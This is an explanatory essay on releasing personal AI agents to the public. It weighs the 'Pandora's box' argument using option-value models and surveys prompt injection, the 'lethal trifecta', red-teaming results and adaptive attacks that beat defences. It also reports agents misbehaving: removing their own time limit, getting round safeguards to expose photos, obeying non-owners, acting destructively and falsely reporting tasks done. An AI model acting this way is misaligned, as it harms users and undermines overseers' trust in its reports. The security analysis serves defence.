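# Releasing personal AI assistants to the public: the arguments for and against

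## What is a personal AI agent, and what does releasing one involve?

A personal AI agent is an AI assistant that carries out tasks for one person through that person's accounts, such as email, calendar, shopping and payments, often without waiting for each instruction. Between August and October 2026, several companies began offering these agents to consumers, including Meta (the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp), OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude). Meta made its agent free to any adult in the countries it served, while others admitted people by invitation, waitlist or subscription. Critics of wide release argue that nobody can foresee its consequences or undo them. Defenders answer that delay deprives people of useful help, slows the discovery of faults and leaves the market to other developers. The strength of both arguments depends partly on what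 the agents do with a person's accounts and how much a company can still change once people have them.

### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot takes a typed question and returns an answer. A personal agent differs in what it can access, what it can do, how much it remembers and what triggers it to act.

A personal AI agent works mainly from the user's accounts, whereas a chatbot works mainly from what the user types. According to The Week's *Muse*, Meta's agent Muse requests access to the user's email and calendar, and it also needs the address book, bank account and credit card to work at full capacity. A user can let Muse read email without letting it send any. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* likewise distinguishes between reading from a connected account and acting in it.

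A chatbot can describe how to cancel a booking, while an agent can open the website and cancel it. Both use a large language model, which produces text. An agent also has "scaffolding", which Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) describe in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* as fairly simple software that prompts the model and converts its output into commands for a browser or another tool. At their workshop in May 2024, they asked one early agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. The products of 2026 are good enough to attract a mass public. Muse passed 10 million downloads in little more than a month, according to Sensor Tower data published by Hindustan Times.

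Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts* explains that chatbots keep a limited record of past conversations, whereas an agent builds a long-running profile of its user. The startup Instinct's agent, for instance, keeps running notes on the user's preferences. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that recalls friends' dietary restrictions before it sends out dinner invitations. The profile therefore also contains facts about the friends, who are non-users (people or businesses affected by an agent that someone else uses).

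Finally, an agent can start work without a new request from its user. It may start at a set time or in response to an event, such as a new message in a connected app. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a standing assignment in which the agent watches an internet bill, flags a price rise and looks for a better deal. Claude Duet, Anthropic's agent, checks the user's connected accounts every few hours. This work needs a computer that stays on, so Muse, Duet and OpenAI's agents, called dots, each run on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software in a data centre.

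None of these traits is unique to agents. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI let ChatGPT users on every plan, including the free one, connect an iCloud mailbox and calendar, search their mail and change calendar entries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Toner and colleagues advise against drawing a single line between agents and other systems. They rate a system as more "agentic" the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the more it plans for itself, and the more directly it acts. They place a simple personal assistant in the middle of that range. A company can therefore hold back a product called an "agent" and still release many of an agent's capabilities in other products.

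### One task, step by step

Suppose that a dental clinic writes to a patient to say that Thursday's appointment has to move. The patient uses a hosted agent, which is an agent that runs on its developer's computers and that the developer can change or switch off there. A typical run would go like this:

1. The new email starts the agent, or the agent finds it at its next check, and reads it. Private data enters here: the message, perhaps with details of the treatment, is now part of the model's input.
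2. The agent opens the calendar to look for free hours. More private data enters, since a calendar shows where the patient will be and with whom as well as when she is free.
3. It consults its memory and finds that she prefers mornings.
4. It opens the clinic's booking page in its own browser and, if the site requires it, signs in. This is the first point at which anything leaves the machine, before any booking exists. Meta says that Muse can use a stored password without seeing it. If the clinic takes bookings only by telephone, Muse can call it, at least in the United States.
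5. It stops and asks the patient to approve the change: cancel Thursday, book Tuesday at half past nine.
6. She agrees, and the agent submits the form. The action has now left, and the clinic's diary is different.
7. It updates the calendar and stores what it learned, such as the dentist's name and the new date. That data stays until someone deletes it.

After the sixth step, the patient can no longer fix a mistake alone, because the clinic may already have given Thursday's slot to someone else. An agent that completes only part of a task can leave the user worse off than if it had done nothing. When a reporter tried Muse for The Straits Times' *Meta rolls out consumer AI agent in Singapore*, it easily reserved a restaurant table but failed to cancel it after trying to log in to an account that did not exist. Toner and colleagues note that a chance of failure at every step makes long tasks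 much less likely to succeed than short ones. If each of the seven steps had an independent 95% chance of success, all seven would succeed about 70% of the time.

Prompt injection is text placed in a web page, email or file that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a forged message from the clinic could tell the agent to forward the patient's other mail. Meta describes this weakness as fundamental and unsolved in all large language models.

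An approval request is a prompt for the user's permission before the agent takes a certain action. OpenAI's agents for businesses request approval by default before changing anything in a connected app, though OpenAI offers a "Never ask" setting for some apps.

A monitor is a separate program that checks an agent's actions and can block them. Muse's monitor, Sentinel, runs on the same virtual machine as Muse but is kept separate from it. Meta says that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval.

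### Degrees of release

The narrowest release is a test among the company's own staff. Meta's employees used Muse, under the internal name Hatch, before the public could, according to *Meta launches Muse AI agent in US with app integration*, a Reuters report in Arab News. At this stage the developer can change anything and can end a trial by telling its own workforce. Meta switched on an experimental Muse feature for half of its employees, in which human contractors quietly placed some of the agent's phone calls. It withdrew the feature in September 2026 after they objected.

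The next option is release by invitation. Instinct admits people whom a friend has invited or whom the company has picked from a waitlist, so the company can slow intake whenever it likes. An invitation-only service can still grow quickly, however. Hindustan Times put the growth in Instinct's users at about 10% a day, a rate that would double their number in just over a week if it continued.

A research preview is an early version that a company offers to a limited group and labels as unfinished. Applicants for Claude Duet give their phone type and briefly describe the work they want to hand over, according to Engadget's *How to use Claude Duet when it rolls out to you*. Anthropic then sends invitations in waves, according to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*. The company can postpone the next wave without taking access away from current users.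 It can also change the product between waves, and has said it is using testers' reports to adjust how often Duet sends messages.

A paid tier limits access by price instead of a waitlist, so the developer no longer picks users one by one. OpenAI first sold dots to individuals only as part of its Pro plans, which start at $100 a month, and later included them in the $20 Plus plan. The developer still sets the price, the usage limits and the countries where the agent is available, and can still rewrite the software overnight.

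Meta has made Muse free for all adults, which removes the price as well. Meta still hosts the agent, so it can restrict a function or shut the service down for everybody at once. Companies do use this power. Anthropic suspended access to two of its hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026 and began to restore it on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). OpenAI no longer offers an earlier product that could also operate a browser, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. A shutdown stops an agent's future actions but does not undo the emails it has sent or the purchases it has made.

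Developers cannot recall an agent once they release it as open source, because anyone may download the code, alter it and run it. The best-known example is OpenClaw, which the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created and which has free access to the user's own computer. Steinberger can publish a corrected version, but he cannot make anyone install it, and he cannot delete the copies that people have altered. Developers therefore lose the most control when they publish the code. Moving from a paid tier to a free one mostly changes how many people a mistake can affect before the developer corrects it.

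Companies often pass through several of these degrees in turn. In a staged release, a company gives access to successively larger groups, deciding at each step whether to go further. Anthropic did this with Cowork, an agent for office tasks. It opened a research preview to subscribers of its expensive Max plan on 12 January 2026, added the cheaper Pro plan four days later, and declared Cowork generally available on Mac and Windows computers on 9 April. When Cowork came to the web and phones in July, Anthropic began with Max subscribers again.

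A developer can also expand the agent's permissions in stages. According to NDTV Profit's *What Is Claude Duet?*, Duet will not trade securities or move money between accounts, even if the user approves. Giving millions of people an agent with such limits and giving a few thousand people an unrestricted one are both partial releases, and the number of users alone would not show that the agents' permissions differ.

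### The main products up to December 2026

The products do not all do the same work. Muse is for household errands. Anthropic designed Duet for professionals and small businesses, and concedes that it is weaker at errands such as buying tickets. The redesigned Siri may not belong in this group, since it lacks most of the others' ability to act alone. Google describes Gemini Spark as a personal agent that works around the clock, as quoted in The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*, but in late November The Week still described it as in testing.

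Meta has released Muse country by country. Its launch announcement named only the United States, but The Straits Times dates the Canadian launch to the same day, and by October people in both countries could use it. Japan followed on 23 October and Singapore on 28 October. In November, Meta released Muse in Australia (Meta, *Muse Is Now Available in Australia*, 2026) and in Britain, where it was available to anyone aged 18 or over (Meta, *Introducing Muse in the UK*, 2026).

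OpenAI extended access to Dots to a cheaper plan and more regions at the same time. At launch, it did not offer them to Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. In November it tested them with selected Plus subscribers, and on 2 December it began opening them to Plus subscribers worldwide (Keverenge and Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*).

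In the table, "not given" marks a detail missing from the coverage named in the last column.

| Product (developer) | First release | Who could use it | Price | Countries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw (Peter Steinberger) | November 2025 | Anyone able to install it | Open-source code, free to download | No national limit | Hindustan Times; The Week |
| Redesigned Siri (Apple) | June 2026 | Users of Apple devices | Not given | Not given | Hindustan Times |
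| Grok Bot (xAI) | August 2026 | Public beta | Not given | Not given | Hindustan Times |
| Instinct (Instinct) | By September 2026 | People invited by a user or picked from a waitlist | Not given | Not given | Hindustan Times |
| Muse (Meta) | 8 September 2026 | Anyone aged 18 or over | Free; in the US, $20 or $100 a month for heavier use | US first; then Canada, Japan, Singapore, Australia and the UK among others | Arab News; The Straits Times; Meta |
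| Dots (OpenAI) | 29 September 2026 | Adults on Pro and Business Premium plans; Plus subscribers from 2 December | Pro from $100 a month; Plus $20 a month | Selected markets at first; worldwide for Plus | OpenAI; Keverenge |
| Claude Duet (Anthropic) | 21 October 2026 | Pro and Max subscribers admitted from a waitlist | Included in plans from $20 a month | US | Engadget; CBS News |
| Gemini Spark (Google) | Not given; in testing in late November 2026 | Not given | Not given | Not given | The Week |

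## What does the "Pandora's box" argument claim, and when is it sound?

In the poet Hesiod's version of the Greek myth, Zeus punished humankind for accepting the gift of fire by sending Pandora, a woman the gods had made, to live on earth. She brought a sealed jar, which later storytellers turned into a box. When she opened it, miseries escaped into the world, and nobody could put them back.

The World Economic Forum's *What Pandora's Box tells us about AI* describes the myth as a cliché of debates about AI. It quotes a warning from technology leaders in 2017: "Once this Pandora's box is opened, it will be hard to close." They meant AI weapons, and a warning about weapons does not automatically carry over to an assistant that rebooks dental appointments. Applied to personal agents, the argument has three premises:

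1. Nobody can foresee all the important consequences of giving these agents to the public.
2. Nobody can undo some of those consequences.
3. Waiting would teach developers or regulators something that could change what they do.

The conclusion is that developers should wait. But someone can accept all three premises and still favour release, because the losses from delay may outweigh the value of the lesson. The argument therefore also needs a comparison of the two.

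### Do the premises fit personal agents?

Gulf News' *Meta’s new AI can read your emails, spend your money* reports that Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, acknowledged that nobody could guarantee that the company's agent, Muse, would never make a mistake. Meta wrote in its launch post, as quoted in TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg's Muse personal AI agent is a work accessory*, that Muse "can and will still make mistakes" but that it expected its safety systems to make them rarer and less damaging. This is a familiar kind of risk, because Meta knows that some emails will go to the wrong person, though it may not know how many.

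The Pandora's box argument concerns effects that nobody has thought to look for. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) gives a small example. An AI research assistant with a strict time limit for a task tried to rewrite the code to remove the limit instead of finishing the task. Its developers could have predicted that it might run out of time, but this shortcut was harder to predict.

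The claim of irreversibility also has support. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks (returning a system to an earlier state) might not work for agents that take consequential and irreversible actions. For example, stopping an agent after it has paid a fraudster does not recover the money.

The premise about learning is more problematic, because it is in tension with the premise about foresight. If nobody had any idea what could go wrong, nobody would know what to test for, and a six-month delay would leave everyone just as ignorant. The argument works only if developers know too little to be confident but enough to design a test, or at least to recognise bad news when it arrives.

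### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known account of this problem is the "dilemma of control" in *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not yet know which changes it needs. By the time they know, it has become so much a part of economic and social life that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908, governments could still have changed how cars were designed and used without much difficulty, but they could not have anticipated the air pollution that cars would cause.

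Controlling a technology later is harder partly for political reasons. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, groups with an interest in a technology's survival gather around it and obstruct controls once its risks become clear. A personal agent could attract such groups quickly. A company can easily withdraw an agent's power to make payments in the first week, but if thousands of shops then redesign their checkouts for agents, they will object to its withdrawal.

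The dilemma gives a reason to act before a technology becomes entrenched, but also a reason to doubt that anyone acting so early knows what to do, so it does not settle whether to release early or late. It also applies to policies other than restrictions. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) finds the same difficulty with measures to stop AI agents from widening the gap between people who have good agents and people who do not, because governments must either intervene early under great uncertainty or wait and risk finding the technology already entrenched.

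Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) points out. He gave up on better prediction and looked for ways to keep decisions correctable. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list several of his proposals, including keeping other options open, managing entrenchment and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error. He also thought a system of many small units was easier to change than one that depended on a few very large ones. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) treats prediction as a second way out, alongside flexible rules, and proposes trying to predict as early as possible the different futures a technology might bring.

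On this reading, Collingridge's work supports releasing an assistant in a form the developer can still correct, whether or not that means releasing it later. A hosted agent with a few thousand users and no access to bank accounts is easier to correct than an open-source agent released after two more years of testing.

### What waiting is worth

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed the concept of quasi-option value for choices such as whether to build on wild land. It is the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It is a form of option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis names three conditions for quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If any of them is missing, delay has no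 value of this kind.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain the reasoning with two periods. A landowner can build on a tract now or later, but cannot restore it after building. The benefit of building is certain in the first period, but may turn out to be positive or negative in the second. An owner who builds at once cannot undo the decision if the later benefit is negative, while an owner who waits can find out first and build only if it is positive. The quasi-option value is how much more waiting is worth when the owner expects to learn this than when the owner does not. An owner who ignores the chance to learn therefore undervalues waiting.

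Waiting for information can still lose more than the information is worth. Fisher and Hanemann wrote their note partly to correct another economist, Freeman, who had confused the value of the information with the overall advantage of leaving the land alone. In their model, leaving the land alone may have no overall advantage, even though the value of the information is always positive. They quote Arrow and Fisher, who say that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way". The theory therefore doesn't support rejecting an action just because it is irreversible.

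An invented example shows how the balance works for an agent. Suppose that an agent is sound with probability 0.9, in which case releasing it brings a gain of 100. With probability 0.1 it has a hidden flaw, and releasing it causes a loss of 500. Releasing it now is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40.

The company could instead spend some months on tests. The delay costs 10 of the gain, so a sound agent now brings 90. If the agent is flawed, the tests expose the flaw with probability q, and the company cancels the release and loses nothing. If they miss it, the company releases the agent and the loss of 500 follows. Waiting is worth

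0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 500 × (1 − q) = 31 + 50q.

Waiting is worth more than 40, the value of releasing now, only if q is greater than 0.18. The term 50q is the quasi-option value, which is the value of the information gained by waiting. If q is 0.1, that information is worth 5, but waiting as a whole is worth 36, so the company should release.

Now suppose the company can recall the agent fast enough to limit the loss to 50. Releasing now is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85. Waiting is worth 76 + 5q, which is only 81 even if the tests are perfect.

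| Chance that tests expose the flaw (q) | Release now, loss of 500 | Wait, loss of 500 | Release now, loss of 50 | Wait, loss of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 31 | 85 | 76 |
| 0.18 | 40 | 40 | 85 | 76.9 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 56 | 85 | 78.5 |
| 1 | 40 | 81 | 85 | 81 |

In both cases, waiting gives up 9 on average (0.9 × 10) and saves 0.1 × q × the loss, so it is better when q × the loss exceeds 90. Even with a perfect test (q = 1), waiting is better only if the loss exceeds 90.

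The result is sensitive to the probability of a flaw. If it is 0.02 instead of 0.1, releasing now is worth 88 and waiting is worth 78.2 + 10q, so the company should wait only if its tests would catch the flaw more than 98% of the time. But on the Pandora's box view, nobody knows this probability, so neither critics nor defenders of release can simply assume the figure that favors their side (0.1 for critics, 0.02 for defenders).

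The decision also depends on who bears the loss. Suppose that 400 of the 500 falls on non-users and the company bears only 100, while it collects the whole gain. Waiting is then worthwhile for the company only if q exceeds 0.9, but it is worthwhile for everyone combined if q exceeds 0.18. Between those thresholds, the company would skip tests that were worth running. The gap would be smaller if the company also captured only part of the gain, which is likely when the product is free.

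### A model of slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may lead to a "disaster", meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. If so, the disaster arrives at a random time and causes damage in every sector that uses the technology. The damage is greater if the technology is more advanced by then, and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

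Society learns by watching. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so "no news is good news". A planner acting for society as a whole should switch a sector to the new technology when the extra output today exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck:

αN − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)N / (ρ − g_N)]

Here O and N are the quality of the old and new technologies, which grow at the rates g_O and g_N, and α measures how well the new technology suits the sector. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket contains what a sector loses if it cannot switch back, which is all the future output of the old technology plus any amount by which the damage δ exceeds the new technology's own output. The discount rate is ρ. As μ falls and N grows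 relative to O, more sectors meet the condition, starting with those where the damage would be smallest.

The main result is that adoption should be gradual, typically slow at first and faster later. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial probability of disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average if it is coming. The damages would be one to five times a sector's output, and a sector would have a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. If the old technology grows at 2% a year and the new one at 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. With those numbers, even the safest sectors stay on the old technology for roughly the first 18 years under the rule above. By then, the probability of disaster has fallen from 20% to about 9%.

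If the new technology grows at 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. A faster-growing technology does more damage if it goes wrong. With faster growth, a short delay also gives up a smaller share of the total benefit, because more of that benefit lies in the distant future. This result depends on damages being large. When Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damages are smaller than the technology's output, gradual adoption is still best, but it should be quicker if the technology grows faster.

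Private firms adopt the technology too early in this model because, as in the invented example, they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since the sectors where a disaster would hurt the public most are not always the ones where it would hurt the firm. One remedy is what Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators let low-damage sectors choose freely and bar high-damage sectors from the technology until a set date. Anthropic's refusal to let Claude Duet trade securities works the same way on a small scale, although the company chose that limit itself.

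The 40 or 60 years should not be applied to personal agents. The paper's examples of harm include mass unemployment and disinformation that damages democracy, which are far more serious than an agent's mistake in booking a restaurant table. Acemoglu and Lensman call their work a first attempt and ask readers to interpret it with caution. They also say faster adoption could become optimal if regulation or something else prevented misuse. The paper's order of adoption applies better to personal agents than its dates do. It suggests starting with uses where mistakes do little harm and expanding to others as evidence accumulates.

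Even that lesson depends on the model's assumption that society learns at the same speed however few people use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, and instead assumes that people are more likely to discover a harm when more of them use the technology. In his model, if society can reverse adoption, full adoption at once is best even when a planner initially expects somewhat more harm than benefit, because use shows whether the harm is real and the planner can then stop. If society cannot reverse adoption, a limited start is often best.

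Fisher and Hanemann drew a similar distinction in 1985. An oil company learns whether a field holds oil only by drilling exploratory wells, but biologists can study the medicinal value of a region's plants without anyone developing the region. They thought the second situation was more common in environmental decisions, but treated this as an empirical question. They also asked how much development is needed to get the information. If a few wells are enough, the need to learn by drilling does not justify developing the whole field. Similarly, the need to find a fault that only real users can reveal might justify a trial with 5,000 users without justifying a release to millions. Whether real use of agents reveals faults that testing misses is a factual question that neither model settles.

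### Objections and replies

Critics often complain that following the argument would have stopped technologies that people now value. Nobody could have foreseen all the effects of electricity or the telephone, and some of those effects were permanent. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) makes a related point about prediction, citing the Haber process, which it traces to military purposes but which later raised farm output enormously, and nuclear power, which also began with weapons. If consequences are unpredictable, the calculation should include unexpected benefits as well as unexpected harms.

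This is a good reply to anyone who demands proof of safety before release. It is weaker against the option-value version, which recommends delay only when a test could change the decision and a mistake would be hard to reverse. A year's delay preserves most of an unexpected benefit, whereas releasing a year too early can cause unexpected harm that is irreversible. This difference shrinks if the delay lasts so long that the product never appears. In the invented example, once waiting loses more than about 56 of the 100, releasing now is better than waiting even for a perfect test.

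Defenders of release also point to past alarms about new media. A columnist at PJ Media, a conservative opinion site, remembers that critics in the 1950s expected television to turn viewers into "zombies" and to standardise thought across the United States. He or she compares worries about AI in the home to these fears and to similar ones about novels in the 18th century, radio in the 1920s and video games in the 1980s. If such alarms usually prove exaggerated, people should assign a lower probability to the next one. In the invented example, cutting the probability of a flaw from 0.1 to 0.02 removed almost all the reason to wait.

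The column is weak evidence for the general claim, though, because it selects alarms that the writer considers mistaken and does not count the warnings that proved right. The writer grants that even television's critics were "partially right in some respects", and admits at the end that nobody fully understands what AI will do in the most private parts of life. The comparison also fits only some of the concerns about agents. Critics of novels and television worried about what those media would do to people's minds and habits, so the history of media panics is relevant to the fear that people will become passive or dependent. It is of little help in judging the risk of leaked mail or mistaken payments, because a television could not send letters or spend money.

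Another objection is that delay can also have unforeseen effects. Gans cites Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability law became a possibility. The prospect of new legal risk may have discouraged work on implants that might have helped patients. Likewise, a company that postpones an agent could lose the team building it, or push impatient users towards a less carefully designed product.

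Supporters of waiting have to accept this, so they cannot treat delay as automatically safe. They can reply that a company can usually end a delay the next day but cannot always undo the effects of a release. That reply is more convincing when the delay has a fixed length and a named test than when it is open-ended. Without a test that could change the decision, q is zero and the delay has only drawbacks.

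### What a company can take back

In the invented example, the conclusion depended entirely on whether recall could cut the loss from 500 to 50. A real release has many effects, and a company can reverse some of them far more easily than others.

A hosted agent's future behaviour is the easiest to change, since the developer can remove a function for every user at once. Other businesses can restrict a hosted agent too. Amazon blocked Muse from its site on 20 September 2026, twelve days after launch, according to Hindustan Times' *Do we really need an AI Tamagotchi?*. If the worst likely fault is double-booking restaurants, the developer can notice it, switch the feature off and apologise. In that case, the argument for months of extra delay is weak.

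Leaked data is different because a company can repair the agent but cannot collect the copies. Reuters reviewed internal posts from Meta's tests of Muse, which reportedly described an agent that circumvented safeguards and exposed personal iCloud photos, according to Gulf News. If such photos reach strangers, Meta cannot get them back. Some leaks do less lasting harm. A bank can replace a stolen card number within days, for example. But an agent's profile of its user may also contain a medical history, which nobody can replace.

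Developers also cannot recall open-source code, such as OpenClaw's, once they have published it. If they get bad news about an agent, they can hold it back only before publication. The argument for waiting is therefore stronger for publishing code than for launching a hosted service with the same abilities.

Habits can be reversed, but not always easily. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) warns that long-term personal agents may create emotional, cognitive, practical or social dependency, though it does not propose to prohibit reliance on them. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that people may hand over sensitive information and autonomy so gradually that they do not notice until they have given up a great deal. Someone who has let an agent manage her calendar for three years can learn to do it again, so the change is not permanent, unlike a leak. Relearning may still be hard, especially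 if she has also lost track of the arrangements the agent made for her. Researchers are unlikely to learn much about this from a short trial, because the effect takes years to build up. Delaying release would help only if they used the time to follow a small group of long-term users.

Businesses can also become dependent on a product, which makes it very hard to withdraw even if its developer could switch it off in an afternoon. Acemoglu and Lensman give schools as an example. Once secondary schools rely on language models like ChatGPT, nobody may be able to remove the models, even if pupils learn less because of them. OpenAI could still turn off the service, but teachers and pupils would have organised their work around it, and competitors would offer replacements. Similarly, a dental clinic that dismissed its receptionist because patients' agents now made the bookings would need to hire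 and train someone before it could manage without the agents.

A developer can recall a hosted agent most easily just after launch, and recall gets harder as people and firms adapt to the agent. This weakens the assurance that a company can always release now and withdraw later. The release date is also only one of the decisions that matter. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that agents could increase fraud and cause failures that spread between systems. It proposes limits on what each agent may do, authenticated credentials and a legal duty to serve the user's interests, rather than a refusal to build agents. Such limits reduce the damage a flaw can do before anyone finds it. For example, a company could let millions of people use an agent that reads calendars and drafts replies, while keeping unsupervised payments in a small trial and not publishing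 the code.

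## How can an agent harm its own user, and how well do safeguards work?

An agent can harm its user by misunderstanding a request, by doing something the user did not allow, or by obeying an instruction that an outsider planted. A safeguard against one of these failures may be useless against another. For example, a filter that catches hostile web pages does not help when an agent misreads its user's request.

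### How agents go wrong

An agent can harm its user by misunderstanding a request, even when no attacker is involved. Suppose a user asks an agent to "clear Friday afternoon", meaning that it should reschedule her meetings, and it cancels them. She had allowed it to change her calendar, so no permission setting would have stopped it. She might have caught the mistake if the agent had shown her a list of the changes first.

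In other cases the user's wishes are clear and the agent acts against them. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. Muse suggested to a buyer that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum price he had set for one item. Meta acknowledged the error, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). Such failures are possible partly because a user's limits often reach the model as text, along with everything else it is processing. The model usually follows that text, but nothing forces it to. Limits are more reliable when separate software enforces them, because they then hold whatever the model produces.

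Prompt injection lets an outsider exploit the same weakness. A model receives the user's request and the contents of an email as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which words come from someone entitled to give it orders. An attacker therefore only has to put text where the agent will read it, which anyone can do by sending an email, without breaking into anything.

An attacker can also keep trying until he finds wording that works on an agent, then send it to everyone who uses that agent. Accidental misunderstandings, by contrast, are scattered across users and tasks, and most are small.

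### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, processes text from strangers and can send information out. Such an agent can read an attacker's email, follow its instructions to collect private data and send that data to the attacker. This theft requires all three abilities. Without private data, there is nothing to steal; if the agent reads only text that its user wrote, the attacker cannot reach it; and if it cannot send anything out, the data stays where it is even if the agent obeys the attacker. Besides email, an agent can send information out by requesting a web page or filling in a form.

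Meta has turned this idea into a design rule, the *Agents Rule of Two*. An agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can reach sensitive systems or data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions. Meta's version covers more than leaks, because an agent that deletes files or buys the wrong thing can hurt its user without revealing any secrets. Meta's explanation, reproduced in the documentation of the software package *rho-cli 0.1.28*, gives the example of an attacker using an email assistant to send fraudulent messages to the user's friends. Meta claims that the rule reduces the severity of such risks "deterministically", meaning the protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

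A useful personal agent almost always has all three properties. To move a dental appointment, the agent described earlier had to read a message from outside, look in a private calendar and submit a form. A company could restrict the agent to messages from known senders, but then it would miss the new receptionist's email, and messages from a friend's hacked account would still get through. So under Meta's own rule, much of the safety of an agent like Muse depends on its user's approval.

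### How often attacks succeed

Developers estimate the risk by red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find faults. Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude for Chrome, an agent that operates a web browser, and published the results in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. Across 123 tests covering 29 attack scenarios, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. In one test, the agent deleted the user's mail without asking because an email told it to delete messages for security reasons. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

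*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger public competition, in which people attacked 22 agents in 44 realistic settings. More than 60,000 of their 1.8 million attempts (about 3%) made an agent break a policy, for instance by giving unauthorised access to data or taking an illicit financial action. That average includes many clumsy attempts. When the researchers built a benchmark from successful attacks, nearly all the agents broke most of the policies within 10 to 100 tries. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer.

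Attacks are much more likely to succeed when the attacker can try repeatedly. When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from a test by the security company Gray Swan that used only strong attacks. A single attempt succeeded about 5% of the time, but an attacker with ten attempts succeeded about a third of the time. That is close to the 40% expected from ten independent attempts at 5% each (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so the first few failures gave the defender little lasting protection.

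A low success rate for known attacks may also be a poor guide to how well new ones will work. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. Most had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

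That result is a reason to be cautious about Meta's published figures on Muse. On 2 November 2026, Meta described a malicious web page that imitated messages from Muse's browsing tool and got the agent to do things its safeguards should have blocked. Meta paid the researcher who found it $90,000. Meta says its filters now catch the original technique and 100 variations, but eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* points out that nobody independent has validated the improvement. Meta also gave no false-positive rate (how often the filters block harmless pages). Blocking 100 variations of one known attack is much easier than stopping an attacker who studies the new filters and designs a different attack.

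Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, had accepted 64 findings from more than 630 submissions and paid out about $1.2 million. The acceptance rate of about 10% does not measure how often safeguards fail, because a researcher may submit a report after thousands of attempts or none, and an accepted flaw might affect every user or almost nobody.

Evidence on OpenClaw, the open-source agent, comes more from individual cases than from measured failure rates. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw agents email accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands. Twenty researchers then interacted with the agents for two weeks, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. The paper documents 11 cases, in which agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions.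 Some agents also reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. The study shows that these failures can happen in a live setting, but it does not measure how often an ordinary user would encounter them.

Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, warned that many OpenClaw users had left their agent's control page open to the internet, according to Krebs on Security (2026). On a badly configured installation, a stranger could read every credential the agent used without having to manipulate the model.

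These 2025 tests used older models than Muse, dots and Duet now use, so the percentages are not the current rates for those products. But a much lower rate could still be serious for a popular agent. If an attacker emails a million users and 0.1% of their agents obey the email, 1,000 people lose data, and sending the emails costs almost nothing.

### What has happened to users

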